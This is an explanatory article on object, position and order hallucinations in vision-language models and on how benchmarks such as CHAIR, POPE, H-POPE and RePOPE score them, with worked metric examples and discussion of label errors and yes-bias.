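# Spatiotemporal hallucinations in vision-language models and how POPE, HallusionBench and later benchmarks measure them

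## What counts as a hallucination about objects, positions and order

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. A spatiotemporal hallucination is a statement that the visual input does not support about which objects are present, where they are or in what order things happened. For example, the model may name an object that isn't in the picture, put a real object on the wrong side of another, or give events in an order the video doesn't show.

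Two benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with known answers) from 2023 shaped how researchers measure such errors. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, which consists of yes/no questions about objects, half of them absent from the image. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains yes/no questions about images and edited copies of them. Later benchmarks cover positions, video and robots. Anyone who builds such a test has to decide what counts as a hallucination, and researchers disagree about that.

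### How a picture becomes text

Most vision-language models have the same basic design, which Li and colleagues describe as a vision encoder, a language model and a network that aligns the two. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes one example, a family of open models from Alibaba. The encoder turns regions of the image into lists of numbers, called features. A small connecting network then compresses each two-by-two block of features into a single "visual token", in the same format the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model uses the visual tokens and the question to write its answer piece by piece.

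The language model receives the encoder's features rather than the pixels, so if those features don't distinguish a bread bin from a toaster, no later component can recover the difference. The language model also has a language prior, which is the set of expectations it learned from its training text, such as what kitchens contain. This prior is already strong before the model receives any visual tokens, because developers train the encoder and the language model separately before aligning them on captioned images and fine-tuning the result to follow instructions. In the first stage of Qwen3-VL's joint training, developers updated only the network connecting the encoder to the language model.

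Models usually receive video as a series of still frames. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 models two timestamped frames per second, up to a limit of 500, so clips longer than 250 seconds were sampled more sparsely. An event that begins and ends between two frames leaves no direct trace in the input. Some models accept video files, but in the evaluation for *Kairos* (2026), a video dataset, only three of the 21 models took video directly: two Gemini models and LLaVA-Video-7B.

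Judging the order of events in a video is hard for these systems. As *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) points out, the encoders in several leading open models process one frame, or one pair of frames, at a time, so nothing in the encoder compares the start of a clip with its end. The language model has to make that comparison using the sequence of tokens and, in Qwen3-VL's case, a written timestamp before each group of frames. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) describes a model that instead uses the motion data in a compressed video file to choose which parts of which frames to keep. On a test of locating repeated movements in time, this beat ordinary frame sampling by 9.7 points with the same number of visual tokens, but frame sampling remained better for small, static details.

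### Errors in one kitchen

In a hypothetical short clip, a kettle stands to the left of a mug on a kitchen counter, and there is no toaster. A hand pours hot water into the mug and then drops in a tea bag, though most people would put the tea bag in first.

*Object hallucination* is reporting an object that is not in the image, such as a toaster on a counter that has none. *Position hallucination* is reporting a wrong spatial relation between objects that are present, such as saying the kettle is to the right of the mug when it is to the left. *Order hallucination* is reporting an order of events that the frames contradict or do not establish. For example, "The person put a tea bag in the mug and poured water over it" contradicts frames that show the water being poured first. If a cupboard and a drawer are both shut in one frame and both open in the next, the frames don't establish which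 opened first, so a confident answer either way is also an order hallucination.

Researchers classify these hallucinations differently. Li and colleagues tested only for whole objects and left number, attributes and positions to future work. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by how much of the picture they involve. It places an object's type, number or location at the object level, its color or shape at the attribute level, and relations between objects at the scene level. Its scene-level example is a left/right swap, like the one with the kettle and the mug.

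A caption that leaves out the mug is incomplete but makes no false claim, so omission is separate from hallucination. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) explicitly make this distinction in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, where they judge whether what the model wrote is true of the image and ignore whether it covered everything.

### The broad and narrow uses of the word

Mickus and colleagues also define hallucination broadly, as any content that the image contradicts or fails to support. They told their annotators to mark factual claims that nobody could verify from the image, but not to mark expressions of uncertainty. If no label is visible, "the tea is Earl Grey" is a hallucination, but "it looks like Earl Grey" is not. Chen and colleagues also include contradictions of established world knowledge.

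The narrow use of "hallucination" covers only statements that the language prior produces, and excludes misperception. It has some precedent in psychology, where, as Chen and colleagues note, a hallucination is a perception-like experience without an external stimulus. Mistaking a bread bin for a toaster would not count, because the bread bin is an external stimulus. The closest parallel in the benchmark literature is the distinction Guan and colleagues draw between "language hallucination" and "visual illusion". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) treats their work as a turning point, after which researchers thought less about mismatches between image and text and more about conflict between a model's memory and its visual input.

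In the kitchen example, the broad use counts every false statement, while the narrow use depends on what caused each one. The toaster counts under the narrow use if the model supplied it because kitchens tend to have toasters, but not if the encoder misrepresented a bread bin. The tea bag is a good candidate for the narrow use, since most written descriptions of making tea put the bag in before the water. The swapped kettle is a poor candidate because text gives little reason to expect a kettle on one side of a mug rather than the other. For the same reason, a strict narrow definition would probably exclude most left/right errors.

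The answer "yes, there is a toaster" looks the same however the model reached it. In *Beyond Language Priors*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual explanation for hallucinations, the model's language prior, is incomplete, especially for short yes/no answers, where there is little surrounding text to mislead the model. They studied LLaVA v1.5, an open model, and measured how closely its internal representation of each image matched that of the accompanying text, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.158 for correct answers and −0.122 for hallucinated ones. When they added noise, reduced the resolution or substituted a weaker visual encoder, the model's average POPE accuracy fell from 0.842 to between 0.739 and 0.822. A stronger encoder raised it to 0.864.

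This is decent evidence that the quality of the visual features matters. It doesn't rule out the prior as a cause, because poorer features also leave more for the prior to fill in. A single wrong "yes" can easily have both causes, and then the narrow use of "hallucination" doesn't clearly include or exclude it.

The broad use of the term is more practical for measurement, because the ground-truth labels used to score answers record what is in the image, not why a model answered as it did. The definitions of object, position and order hallucination above are all broad for this reason. The cause of an error also makes no difference to someone relying on the answer. A robot sent to fetch the toaster fails either way. The narrow distinction is useful for repairing the model, since a better encoder will do little to fix errors caused by a strong prior.

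Definitions of hallucination also vary in research on text-only models. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), which looks at those models, found that just 35% of recent hallucination papers define the term as confident incorrectness. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

### Distorted and fabricated content in video

*Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models, divides errors by whether the clip contains evidence for what the model describes. In *dynamic distortion*, the evidence is there, but the model gets the thing's identity or its development over time wrong. In *content fabrication*, the clip contains no clear evidence for the claim, which comes from learned associations or the soundtrack.

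Dynamic distortion includes wrong order, wrong duration and wrong counts of repeated actions, as well as confusing one person or scene with another. Content fabrication includes actions the model infers from an object, events it infers from a setting, and actions or emotions it takes from the audio even though the visuals contradict them. In the survey's example, the sentence "The person is standing up" is distortion if the video shows someone sitting down and the model has reversed the movement, but fabrication if nobody changes posture.

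Under Huang and colleagues' scheme, the reversed order of events involving the tea bag in the kitchen example is a distortion, because both events are visible. "The person is cooking dinner" would be a fabrication based on the setting. The toaster and the misplaced kettle fit less well, because the scheme covers errors that unfold over time and deliberately excludes static errors that a single image can produce.

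The scheme is easier to apply than the narrow use because an annotator can check whether a sit-to-stand movement appears on screen. But its definition of fabrication also mentions what drives the claim, which an annotator can't see. A model might report a nonexistent movement because of a compression artifact rather than a learned association.

Of the 19 video benchmarks the survey lists, eight concern order, duration and counting, and only three concern confused identities or scenes.

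### When a true answer is unsupported

If a model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether a kitchen clip contains a kettle, it may have seen the kettle, or it may answer "yes" for every kitchen. A tester who checks only that answer can't tell which.

Vision-language models can often answer visual questions correctly without seeing the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, visual questions without the images. Across six benchmarks, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. Some of that is luck, and how much depends on the number of answer options. On a balanced yes/no test, a model with 80% accuracy would keep 62.5% of it by guessing at random. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without images, and it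 beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on held-out questions. Luck can't explain that result, which was possible because the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

(Their vocabulary differs again. Asadi and colleagues keep "hallucination" for invented details about an input that exists, and call the description of an image nobody supplied a "mirage".)

Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, tested support more directly. They cut each scene into layers, one per object plus a background, showed models the full image with its layers, and asked for an answer and the layers that supported it. Eleven open models averaged 58.7% on the answers but got both the answer and the evidence right only 9.0% of the time. Gemini-3.7-Flash, the best model in the study, scored 88.3% on the answers and 47.4% on answer and evidence together.

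That comparison is harsh, because the cited layers had to match the annotated set exactly, and a model could use the right layer but cite the wrong one. The timing results are stronger evidence, because an answer given before its supporting layer arrives can't be based on that layer. When layers arrived one by one over a conversation, average accuracy was 42.0%, but it fell to 27.0% when the researchers counted only answers that came after the supporting layer.

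The same habit produces false answers when the scene doesn't match expectations. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced the object each question asked about with a different object but kept the question, so the correct answer was always "no". Six open models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. Evaluators therefore value matched pairs, which are two test items that differ only in the evidence being tested and have different correct answers.

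### Scoring yes/no answers

A yes/no question about an object has four possible outcomes. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions, 50 about objects that are present and 50 about objects that are absent, and the model answers like this:

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 45 true positives (TP) | 5 false negatives (FN) |
| Object absent | 20 false positives (FP) | 30 true negatives (TN) |

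The 20 false positives are the object hallucinations. The 5 false negatives are misses, where the model answered "no" about objects that were in the image. The usual metrics combine these counts in different ways.

- **Accuracy**, the share of all answers that are correct: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 75/100 = 75%.
- **Precision**, the share of "yes" answers that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 45/65 ≈ 69%.
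- **Recall**, the share of present objects that the model confirms: TP / (TP + FN) = 45/50 = 90%.
- **F1 score**, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 90/115 ≈ 78%.
- **False-positive rate**, the share of questions about absent objects that the model answers with "yes": FP / (FP + TN) = 20/50 = 40%.

An F1 score of 78% seems high for a model that says two in five absent objects are present. Part of the reason is that the F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so a model gets no direct credit for correctly saying that an object, such as a toaster, is absent.

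Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of questions. If the same model were asked about 200 absent objects instead of 50, it would produce 80 false positives, and precision would drop to 36% and F1 to about 51%. The false-positive rate would still be 40%, so it is the better measure for applying results from a balanced test to a setting where most of the objects one could ask about are absent.

The "False Positive Ratio" that Guan and colleagues report is the share of *wrong answers* that are "yes", which is different from the false-positive rate. In the example, the ratio is 20 out of 25, or 80%, while the false-positive rate is 40%.

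For positions and order, false negatives count as hallucinations as well as false positives. If the kettle is to the left of the mug and the model answers "no" when asked whether it is, the table records a false negative, but the model has still got the relation wrong. A false-positive rate alone would miss these errors. The table also has no cell for "unclear", so whoever runs the test has to decide how to score withholding, where a model declines to answer because the input does not settle the question.

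## Testing for absent objects with CHAIR and POPE

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which measures how often captions mention objects that are not in the image. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that CHAIR scores changed a lot with the wording of the prompt. They designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which uses yes/no questions instead of captions. Researchers still report both measures and have adapted them to the plans that robots follow.

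### Counting false objects in captions

In 2018, the standard scores for captions measured how closely a caption matched ones that people had written for the same image, so a caption that mentioned an absent object could outscore an accurate one. Rohrbach and colleagues illustrated this with a photograph of a woman on the phone. One model generated "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", though there was no bench, and got 0.87 on CIDEr, one of the standard scores. Another model generated the accurate caption "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and got 0.54.

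CHAIR checks each object mentioned in the caption against a list of what the image contains. It has two versions, and lower scores are better on both.

- **CHAIRi**, the share of mentioned objects that are false: hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned.
- **CHAIRs**, the share of captions with at least one false object: captions with a hallucinated object / all captions.

One of the three objects mentioned in the bench caption (a person, a phone and a bench) is hallucinated, so the caption's CHAIRi is 1/3. For CHAIRs, it counts as one hallucinated caption.

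To find the objects, a program turns each word into its singular form and looks it up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. The list covers only the 80 types of object that annotators labeled in COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. The ground truth combines the outlines that annotators drew around objects with captions that people wrote, because each source misses some objects. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which appear only in the captions, and caption writers leave out much of what they see. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one source, the hallucination rates came out too high.

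Matching words to labels also causes errors. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an empty park that a model describes as a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon. CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination, although the caption doesn't claim that anyone is there. CHAIR can also miss hallucinations. If a caption describes two people in a picture of one person, both mentions match the label "person" and count as correct.

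CHAIR is also limited to COCO's 80 object types, as *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) notes. It could catch an invented toaster but not an invented kettle, because kettles aren't among those types. A later metric, ALOHa, avoids the fixed list by using a language model to pick out the objects in a caption. It then compares them with objects from human captions and from an automatic object detector.

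### How a reworded prompt changes the score

Li and colleagues ran CHAIR on five open vision-language models from 2023, using 2,000 COCO images and two prompts that mean nearly the same thing. The share of LLaVA's captions that contained a false object was 32.7% with the prompt "Generate a short caption of the image" and 62.7% with "Provide a brief description of the given image". For mPLUG-Owl, it rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. The prompt also changed how models ranked on CHAIRi. LLaVA was slightly better than MultiModal-GPT with the "short caption" prompt (10.5% against 11.1%) but slightly worse with the "brief description" prompt (18.8% against 18.2%).

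Much of this probably comes from caption length. LLaVA's captions grew from an average of 64 words to 91, and mPLUG-Owl's from 36 to 99. CHAIRs tends to rise as captions name more objects. If each object had an independent 10% chance of being false, 27% of captions naming three objects would contain a false one, compared with 57% of captions naming eight. But LLaVA's CHAIRi, which divides by the number of objects mentioned, also nearly doubled, so a larger share of the objects in its longer captions were false. InstructBLIP wrote about eight words with either prompt, and its CHAIRs barely changed (3.7% and 3.4%).

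The longer captions did contain more false objects, as their CHAIR scores indicated. But the score depends on the prompt as well as the model, which makes it hard to compare models that write at different lengths. Rohrbach and colleagues had found no obvious link between caption length and hallucination, but their captions averaged only nine words.

Matching the length doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can write long captions that name few objects. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) studied four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a later LLaVA model. Developers had trained them to hallucinate less through preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. The original model's CHAIRi was 14.4%, and the four trained versions scored between 3.4% and 12.1%. But they also named fewer of the objects present, and recall fell from 80.5% to between 65.1%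 and 76.2%, while the captions still averaged 75 to 93 words.

Lee then made the original model stop writing earlier, so that its recall matched that of each trained version. For three of the four versions, this reproduced 58% to 86% of the improvement in CHAIRi without any training. The fourth had improved too little for a useful estimate. A lower CHAIR score is therefore weak evidence of better vision unless recall is reported with it.

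Repetition also affects the score. More than half of the object mentions in these captions repeated a type the caption had already named. When Lee counted each type once per caption, the original model's hallucination rate rose from 14.4% to 26.4%, so most of the repeated mentions must have been of real objects.

### Which objects models invent

The objects that models invent follow patterns. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found that all but one of the models they tested hallucinated dining tables more than any other object, often after words such as "sitting". They also saw models add laptops to captions for pictures of cats and chairs to captions for pictures of dogs.

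Li and colleagues tested whether models invent objects that are common in their training data, and whether they invent objects that often appear alongside what is in the picture. Most of these models' instruction data was based on COCO, so COCO's statistics could stand in for those of the training data.

Across four models, the ten most common of the 80 object types made up 43.1% to 56.9% of all hallucinated objects. In images that contained a dining table, the ten types that most often appear with dining tables made up 53.5% to 71.8% of the hallucinated objects.

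The frequency result is stronger than it looks, because a common object is absent from fewer images, which gives a model fewer chances to invent it. But these figures don't separate the two hypotheses very well. Chairs are common both throughout COCO and around dining tables, so an invented chair supports both hypotheses.

Later work on LLaVA-1.5-7B fits the co-occurrence hypothesis. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) reports that 67.9% of the model's hallucinated objects were among the five objects that most often appear with an object it named correctly. The paper also reports that 98% co-occur with a correctly named object, but that figure means little alone because most pairs of everyday objects appear together somewhere in a large collection of photographs.

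Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, looked for the source of the bias inside the models. They took 500 images from COCO's training set, covered one object in each with a black patch, and asked the models whether it was there. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states, even those from the deepest layers, were right about 95% of the time on the covered images, while the models' own answers were right about 81% of the time. This suggests that the models mostly had the information and that the final layer, which turns internal states into words, failed to use it. That layer also favored absent objects that often appear with ones in the picture, such as a TV when the picture showed a remote control.

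Better vision still helped, and it mattered more than the size of the language model. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which adapts its resolution to the image, correctly answered "no" for 66% of the covered images, compared with 49% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

### How POPE works

POPE uses these findings to choose its questions. Li and colleagues built the standard version as follows.

1. They picked 500 images at random from COCO's validation set, each with more than three labeled objects.
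2. For each image, they wrote three questions about objects in the labels, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "yes".
3. They wrote three more questions about objects missing from the labels. The correct answer is "no".
4. They repeated the third step with three different ways of choosing the absent objects, which gave three sets of 3,000 questions.
5. They put every question to the model and looked for "yes" or "no" in its answer.

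The three ways of choosing absent objects are meant to be increasingly difficult.

- **Random sampling** takes any of COCO's object types that the image lacks.
- **Popular sampling** takes the types that appear most often in the whole dataset, leaving out those in the image.
- **Adversarial sampling** takes the types that most often co-occur with the objects in the image, again leaving out those that are really there.

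For a picture of a kitchen with an oven and a sink, random sampling might produce a question about a zebra, popular sampling one about a car, and adversarial sampling one about a refrigerator. According to *RePOPE* (2025), which examines errors in POPE's labels, the three sets share the same images and the same "yes" questions. A model that does worse on the adversarial set is therefore making more mistakes on the questions about absent objects.

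Li and colleagues also built a version of POPE for images without human labels, using the automatic segmentation tool SEEM to list the objects. On COCO, the three models they tested kept the same ranking, but most scores were lower. MiniGPT-4's F1 score in the adversarial setting fell from 71.37 to 62.70. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to SEEM's finer division of the image, though labeling errors would also lower the scores.

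### Reading the 2023 results

The five models Li and colleagues tested are long out of date, but their results are still useful for interpreting POPE scores. The table gives their F1 scores as percentages, along with false-positive rates calculated from the published figures.

| Model | F1, random | F1, popular | F1, adversarial | False-positive rate, random | False-positive rate, popular | False-positive rate, adversarial |
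|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 89.29 | 83.45 | 78.45 | 16.5% | 31.2% | 44.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 78.86 | 72.21 | 71.37 | 27.0% | 45.8% | 50.1% |
| LLaVA | 68.65 | 67.72 | 66.98 | 90.9% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 68.06 | 66.79 | 66.82 | 92.9% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 66.68 | 66.67 | 66.67 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

A model that answers "yes" to every question gets all 1,500 questions about present objects right and all 1,500 about absent objects wrong. Its accuracy and precision are both 50% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 66.67%. MultiModal-GPT got these scores on the popular and adversarial sets.

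LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl did hardly any better. The model with an F1 of 68 confirms more than nine in ten absent objects. A model that flipped a coin would confirm only half of them, yet its F1 would be lower, at about 50.

InstructBLIP was the best of the five, and its F1 scores hide a lot. POPE has equal numbers of present and absent objects, so the false-positive rate follows from precision and recall:

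False-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

On the random set, InstructBLIP's precision was 85.08% and its recall was 93.93%, so its false-positive rate was 0.9393 × 0.1492 / 0.8508, or about 16.5%. The same calculation gives 31.2% for the popular set and 44.6% for the adversarial set. At these rates, the model wrongly answered "yes" for about 247, 468 and 669 of the 1,500 absent objects in each set. From the random set to the adversarial set, its F1 fell by only 11 points, while its false-positive rate nearly tripled.

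This calculation uses the standard definitions of precision and recall. Li and colleagues mistakenly describe precision as the share of "yes" questions that a model answers correctly, and recall as the share of "no" questions. By that description, MultiModal-GPT would have had a recall of zero on the popular set, because it answered "yes" to every question, but they report 100%.

### Checks on prompt wording and captions

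Li and colleagues argued that POPE is more stable than CHAIR because a yes/no question leaves less room for interpretation. To test this, they gave LLaVA four wordings of the POPE question, such as "Can you see a chair in the image?", and four wordings of the caption prompt. LLaVA's F1 score on POPE ranged from 66.67 to 68.65 (standard deviation 0.78), while its CHAIRi score ranged from 10.5 to 18.8 (standard deviation 3.22).

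LLaVA was a poor choice for this test of question wording. With the standard wording, it answered "yes" to about 95% of the questions in the random set, so its F1 was close to the 66.67 that a model would score by always answering "yes". One of the other wordings produced exactly that score. A model that answers "yes" almost regardless of the image will keep doing so under almost any wording. A similar test on InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4 would have been much more informative.

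Li and colleagues also checked whether the models' yes/no answers agreed with their captions. They used InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 for this check because these two gave a more balanced mix of yes and no answers. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 and mentioned five of them. InstructBLIP answered "yes" for all 664 objects that its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034.

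This is good evidence that a model's "no" answers are meaningful, but weaker evidence about its false "yes" answers, which are the hallucinations POPE is meant to detect. A model can say that an absent refrigerator is present when asked, yet never mention one in a caption. InstructBLIP seems to have done this often. Fewer than 4% of its captions contained a false object, but it answered "yes" for 44.6% of the absent objects in the adversarial set. Its captions were about eight words long, so they had little room to contradict its answers.

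*THRONE* (2024), a benchmark for hallucinations in free-form text, found a similar gap. Newer models generally did better on POPE but slightly worse on THRONE's free-form descriptions. Evaluators interested in both kinds of error therefore need to measure them separately.

### How a program reads "yes" and "no"

To score POPE, a program has to tell "yes" answers from "no" answers. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) found in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* that the method it uses can change the score by several points.

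A language model's vocabulary has several entries for "yes" that differ in capitalization or a leading space. One way to score POPE is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to a single "yes" entry and a single "no" entry. Jayakumar and Thilak tried this on LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that, in 9,000 questions, the model never produced either of the two entries and always used the capitalized forms with a leading space. On the adversarial set, scoring with the unused pair turned 660 correct "no" answers into false positives and lowered F1 from 82.21 to 76.08.

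A comparison of six papers found adversarial POPE scores for unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B ranging from 73.54 to 82.07. None of the papers stated how the model's answers were classified as yes or no. Prompt format and numerical precision could also explain the spread, so the effect of the classification method is unknown. Whatever the cause, a difference of a few points between POPE scores from separate papers is not good evidence that one model hallucinates less.

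The full counts that Jayakumar and Thilak published also show why F1 can be a poor guide to hallucination. With its answers read correctly, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered yes for 43 of the 1,500 absent objects in the random set, a false-positive rate of 2.9%, compared with 7.5% on the popular set and 12.1% on the adversarial set. Its F1 on the random set was 87.13, lower than InstructBLIP's 89.29 in 2023, because it missed 309 present objects while InstructBLIP missed only about 91. But InstructBLIP had nearly six times as many false positives, so LLaVA-1.5-7B is the better choice for someone mainly worried about invented objects, despite its lower F1.

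### What high scores leave out

Recent open models do well on POPE. In *Seeing without Looking*, seven of them correctly answered 94% to 98% of a 300-question subset. The subset may have been easier than the full benchmark, because LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 94% on it but 83% to 88% on the three full sets in Jayakumar and Thilak's run.

Models can reach such scores with little of the image. When the researchers randomly deleted three quarters of the visual tokens, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B fell by only about three points. The models did use the image to some extent, since most of them dropped to about 50% accuracy without it. But coarse information about the scene seems to be enough to answer many of the questions.

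The researchers also covered the object in question with a black box that hid its outline. The seven models still answered "yes" in 44% to 84% of cases. Some of those answers may be sensible guesses about what is behind the box. The results also show how much the surrounding scene can lead a model to answer "yes", the weakness that adversarial sampling targets.

POPE also tests only a small share of the objects a model could hallucinate. *THRONE* notes that POPE's three question sets together cover at most nine absent object types per image, out of the 80 types in COCO. When *THRONE* extended POPE to every type in every image, scores fell sharply for all 11 models tested. Some of that drop may only reflect the larger share of questions about absent objects, which lowers precision by itself.

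### Extending POPE to attributes

Li and colleagues left counts, attributes and positions to later work. Pham and Schott (2024) took up attributes in *H-POPE* (Hierarchical POPE). Its questions first cover whether an object is present, then its color, material or shape. Each image has two object questions and four attribute questions, with equal numbers of true and false attributes. The attribute labels come from LSA, which combines annotations from six earlier datasets.

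Pham and Schott used POPE's three sampling methods on 994 images and added a fourth, *image-based adversarial* sampling, on 926. This method pairs an object with an attribute of a different object in the same picture. For example, if a picture shows a road sign and a green tree, the question might be whether the road sign is green. A model that only detects something green will get this wrong.

The three models tested had about seven billion parameters each. With random sampling, InstructBLIP answered 85.8% of the object questions correctly but only 72.2% of the attribute questions. LLaVA's scores were 80.9% and 66.6%. mPLUG-Owl was slightly better on attributes (57.2%) than on objects (53.8%), but it answered "yes" to 93% of the object questions, so its object score could not have been much above 50%.

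Image-based sampling lowered accuracy on attributes to 64.1% for InstructBLIP and 64.8% for LLaVA. Over all questions, LLaVA scored slightly lower with the ordinary adversarial sampling based on co-occurrence (67.9%) than with image-based sampling (68.3%), and mPLUG-Owl scored lowest with random sampling. Pham and Schott's results therefore don't quite support their claim that image-based sampling is the hardest setting for all the models.

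The models' preference for "yes" also didn't carry over to questions about attributes. They answered "yes" to between 55% and 93% of the object questions, depending on the model and sampling method, but to 34% to 51% of the attribute questions. Using the object questions to correct for yes-bias could therefore make the attribute results worse.

Pham and Schott also got similar results whether they asked the questions one after another in a single chat or asked each one separately. This is somewhat better evidence than the LLaVA experiment that yes/no testing is stable, because InstructBLIP and this version of LLaVA gave a real mix of yes and no answers.

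But attributes are harder to label than objects. H-POPE covers only color, material and shape because a false attribute must be incompatible with the object's true ones, and even within these categories, some attributes overlap. In one published example, the labels describe a fence as both iron and metal. When asked whether the fence was iron, the model answered that it was made of metal, and the benchmark counted this as an error.

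## Checking a POPE score for label errors and yes-bias

POPE has the same kind of problem as the iron fence example in H-POPE. It relies on COCO's annotations to determine whether an object is present, and some of those annotations are wrong. Corrected labels now exist for the standard version of POPE. The raw counts of right and wrong answers show whether a model tends to report objects that aren't there or miss ones that are.

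### Relabeling POPE's images

In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein describe how two annotators rechecked all 500 images and agreed on a new label for each question. They chose "yes" if the object was visible, "no" if it wasn't, and "ambiguous" if they couldn't decide, often because the answer depended on what counts as the object.

| POPE's original label | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
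| "Yes" (same questions in all three sets) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random set | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular set | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial set | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", all three sets | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels came from confusing similar or related objects. COCO's annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, parsley as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The wrong "no" labels were for objects that are easy to overlook, such as people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player, and a thin stripe of carrot in coleslaw. The annotators were also inconsistent on ambiguous cases, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear or whether an airport vehicle is a car.

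The way POPE chooses questions probably explains much of the imbalance. Its "yes" questions ask about objects that annotators marked in the image, so any mistaken mark can produce a wrong label. A "no" label is wrong only if the question happens to name an object the annotators overlooked. This is rare when the object is picked at random from 80 types, because most types are clearly absent from any given photograph. It happens more often in the popular and adversarial sets, which ask about objects that are more likely to be present.

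The 13.8% figure for ambiguous labels is less reliable than the 9.3% figure for wrong ones. Another pair of annotators would probably agree that parsley isn't broccoli, but they might well count different cases as ambiguous.

### How the corrections reorder models

Neuhaus and Hein reversed the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open models. The most important change was to 139 questions whose labels went from "yes" to "no" in every set. This turned a model's "yes" to one of these questions from a true positive into a false positive, and a "no" from a false negative into a true negative.

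The table shows what this did to two models, InternVL2.5-26B and the much smaller Ovis2-4B. The counts are averages over the three sets.

| Model and labels | True positives | False positives | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B, original | 1,402 | 217 | 98 | 87.1% | 93.5% | 90.1% | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-26B, corrected | 1,168 | 215 | 12 | 84.8% | 99.0% | 91.3% | 10 |
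| Ovis2-4B, original | 1,294 | 86 | 206 | 93.9% | 86.3% | 89.9% | 3 |
| Ovis2-4B, corrected | 1,124 | 84 | 56 | 93.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 1 |

InternVL2.5-26B answers "yes" more readily than Ovis2-4B, which helped its score under the original labels. Its recall was 7.2 points higher, enough to make up for precision that was 6.8 points lower. But many of the objects that Ovis2-4B had "missed" were absent or ambiguous, so correcting the labels reduced the recall gap to 3.7 points. The precision gap grew to 8.3 points, and InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth.

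The top eight models were originally within 0.8 points of each other, so the change in rank is less dramatic than it sounds. The rankings by precision and by recall stayed roughly the same. The corrections mostly changed how much F1 rewarded frequent "yes" answers.

Correcting the labels also affected the three sets differently. On the random set, false positives roughly doubled for most models (from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B and from 24 to 49 for Ovis2-4B), because there were so few originally that the 139 reversed labels made a big difference. On the adversarial set, the two models' false positives fell, from 361 to 317 and from 146 to 123, because some of the objects counted as hallucinations were actually in the images or were ambiguous.

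F1 scores on the original and corrected labels aren't directly comparable. The corrected sets contain more absent objects than present ones, so a model that always answers "yes" would score between 59% and 61%, depending on the set, instead of the 66.67% it would score on the original labels.

### Two models with similar F1 scores

Even with correct labels, models with similar F1 scores can have very different error rates, as InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B did. The next table compares two newer models on the original adversarial set. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO is InternVL2.5-26B with additional preference training, and PaliGemma-3B is a small model from Google.

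| | InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | PaliGemma-3B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,439 | 1,160 |
| False positives | 506 | 78 |
| Misses | 61 | 340 |
| True negatives | 994 | 1,422 |
| F1 score | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| False-positive rate | 33.7% | 5.2% |
| Share of present objects missed | 4.1% | 22.7% |
| Share of questions answered "yes" | 64.8% | 41.3% |

The F1 scores are only 1.2 points apart, but InternVL2.5-26B-MPO produced more than six times as many false positives as PaliGemma-3B. F1 gives false positives and misses the same weight in its denominator, so PaliGemma-3B's 340 misses largely cancel out the benefit of its fewer false positives. That benefit would count for more if most of the queried objects were absent.

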